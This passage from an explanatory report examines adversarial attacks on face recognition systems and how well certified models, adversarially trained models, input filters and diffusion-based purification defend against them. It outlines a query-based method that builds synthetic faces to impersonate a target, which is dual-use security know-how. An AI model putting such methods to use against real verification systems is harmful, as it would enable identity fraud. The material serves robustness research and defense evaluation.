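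The noise may also explain why DiffPrivate transferred less well between models than BoundStyle. On LFW, the vision transformer accepted 49% of the pairs when the attacker had full access to it, but 90% to 97% when the edits were made using convolutional networks. If the edits had worked only through visible changes, the choice of source model should have mattered less.

A natural-looking result does not prove that an attack works through features that people can see. A model trained on DiffPrivate's pictures might learn mainly to resist the noise. This is one reason the researchers built an attack that can change a picture only through the generator's latent code.

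### What a certificate guarantees

Testing a model against particular attacks can't rule out a better attack. A certificate can do so within limits, because it is a mathematical proof that no change shorter than some length r can alter the model's decision on a given photograph.

One way to certify a face model's robustness is to build a network whose embedding never changes by more than the image does, measured in Euclidean distance. If a photograph's embedding is 0.3 from the nearest point where the model's decision would change, no pixel change with a Euclidean length below 0.3 can change that decision.

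Randomized smoothing is another way. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's answers. If the most likely answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged answer is safe up to

r = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is 1.28 × σ. The guarantee covers the averaged model, not the original network.

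Pérez and colleagues applied smoothing to semantic edits by adding random changes to attributes such as pose and age instead of to pixels. They found that certified accuracy was "remarkably low" even for edits they judged to preserve the person's identity. They took this as proof that stronger attacks would succeed, but a missing certificate shows only that the method could not rule them out.

### Synthetic faces against robust and certified models

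The synthetic faces in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, which did well against Amazon's service, also give a test of these defenses. The researchers tried them on four adversarially trained models from the RobFR benchmark and on a model by Paik and colleagues with certificates against pixel perturbations. They set each threshold at a false accept rate of one in a thousand on LFW:

| Model | Threshold (cosine) | Genuine pairs accepted | Success of synthetic faces |
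|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.231 | 84.0% | 76–91% |
| CosFace, PGD training | 0.484 | 28.5% | 0% |
| ArcFace, PGD training | 0.590 | 38.9% | 0% |
| CosFace, TRADES | 0.768 | 51.9% | 0% |
| ArcFace, TRADES | 0.918 | 12.8% | 0% |

The attack does not contradict the certificate, which covers only pictures within a short distance of a given photograph. A synthetic face is a new picture of a different-looking person. If its pixel values typically differ from those of the target's photograph by 50 steps out of 255, the Euclidean length of the difference is about 38 for a 112 × 112 crop with values scaled from 0 to 1, far beyond any usual perturbation budget. A certificate also doesn't show that the model's original decision is right. If the model accepts a synthetic face as the target, the certificate guarantees only that a little noise won't change this mistake.

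The attacker queries the system for the similarity between the target and 100 comparison faces that share an attribute, such as being female. The attacker then uses the scores to compute the combination of those faces' embeddings closest to the target's, and a generator turns the result into a picture. A random direction in 512 dimensions has an average cosine of about √(100/512) = 0.44 with its best approximation in a 100-dimensional subspace, which is well above the certified model's threshold.

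The zeros for the adversarially trained models are less impressive than they look. At the chosen thresholds, these models reject between 48% and 87% of genuine pairs, too many for use at a border gate. All four thresholds are also above 0.44. If the embeddings have 512 numbers and spread evenly over the sphere, the attack would need at least 120 to 431 comparison faces by the researchers' formula.

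Another reason, the researchers suggest, is that the similarity scores of adversarially trained models differ so much from those of the researchers' own model that the scores mislead the attack. Consistent with this, synthetic faces made without any scores did better against these four models than faces made with scores, although the scores helped against the certified model.

The threshold evidently matters a lot. In another experiment, the researchers changed the ArcFace loss to bring photographs of the same person closer together, which moved the threshold from about 0.2 to between 0.3 and 0.4. The new model accepted 2.5% to 15.5% of the synthetic faces, while two ordinary models accepted more than 96%.

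### Filters and purification

Input filters try to remove a perturbation before the photograph reaches the model. They need no retraining and usually cost little accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested three of them on LFW. The table shows the median change needed for dodging under a 20-step attack and under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which takes 100 steps and searches for the smallest Euclidean change. The ordinary softmax model is there for comparison:

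| Defense | Clean accuracy | 20 steps, per pixel | 20 steps, Euclidean | Carlini–Wagner, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax model) | 99.6% | 1.66 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 1.36 | 0.75 |
| Fewer colour levels | 99.6% | 2.00 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 2.05 | 1.86 |
| Adversarial training | 91.3% | 10.34 | 2.37 | 2.06 |

JPEG compression seems to help against the 20-step attack, but the benefit disappears under the more thorough one. Random resizing and padding almost matches adversarial training under the Euclidean measure and reduces accuracy far less. But it relies on the attacker not knowing the exact size and position of the face, and an attacker who averages the gradient over many random versions could probably succeed with a smaller change to the image.

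Purification rebuilds the photograph rather than just filtering it. DiffPure, the method tested in *StyleAT*, adds random noise to the picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and, ideally, the attacker's pattern. Against DiffPrivate, it raised accuracy by up to 36.6 percentage points, and at moderate and large edits it helped more than any of the simpler filters. Against BoundStyle, it lowered accuracy by up to 6.0 points. An aged face or a turned head survives the noise because it is part of the visible picture, and the rebuilding may blur details that would have helped identify the person. The attacker in this test did not account for DiffPure, so the gain against DiffPrivate might shrink against one who did.

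Training a model against one kind of change can also make it less accurate against another. A defense that trains models on pictures with adversarial patches raised the ResNet's accuracy on LFW by up to 13.8 points against DiffPrivate, but lowered the RepVGG's accuracy against BoundStyle's largest edits from 40.5% to 34.5%.

These failures have a common cause. An edit that turns the head or ages the skin changes many pixel values by far more than 8 steps, so it can reverse features that no allowed pixel perturbation could. These features are robust to pixel perturbations, and people can see them. A face model that used no non-robust features could still mistake an older-looking picture of Anna for someone else. So removing non-robust features isn't enough. A model also has to learn which visible changes preserve a person's identity, and people often can't judge this themselves when the edits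 are larger.
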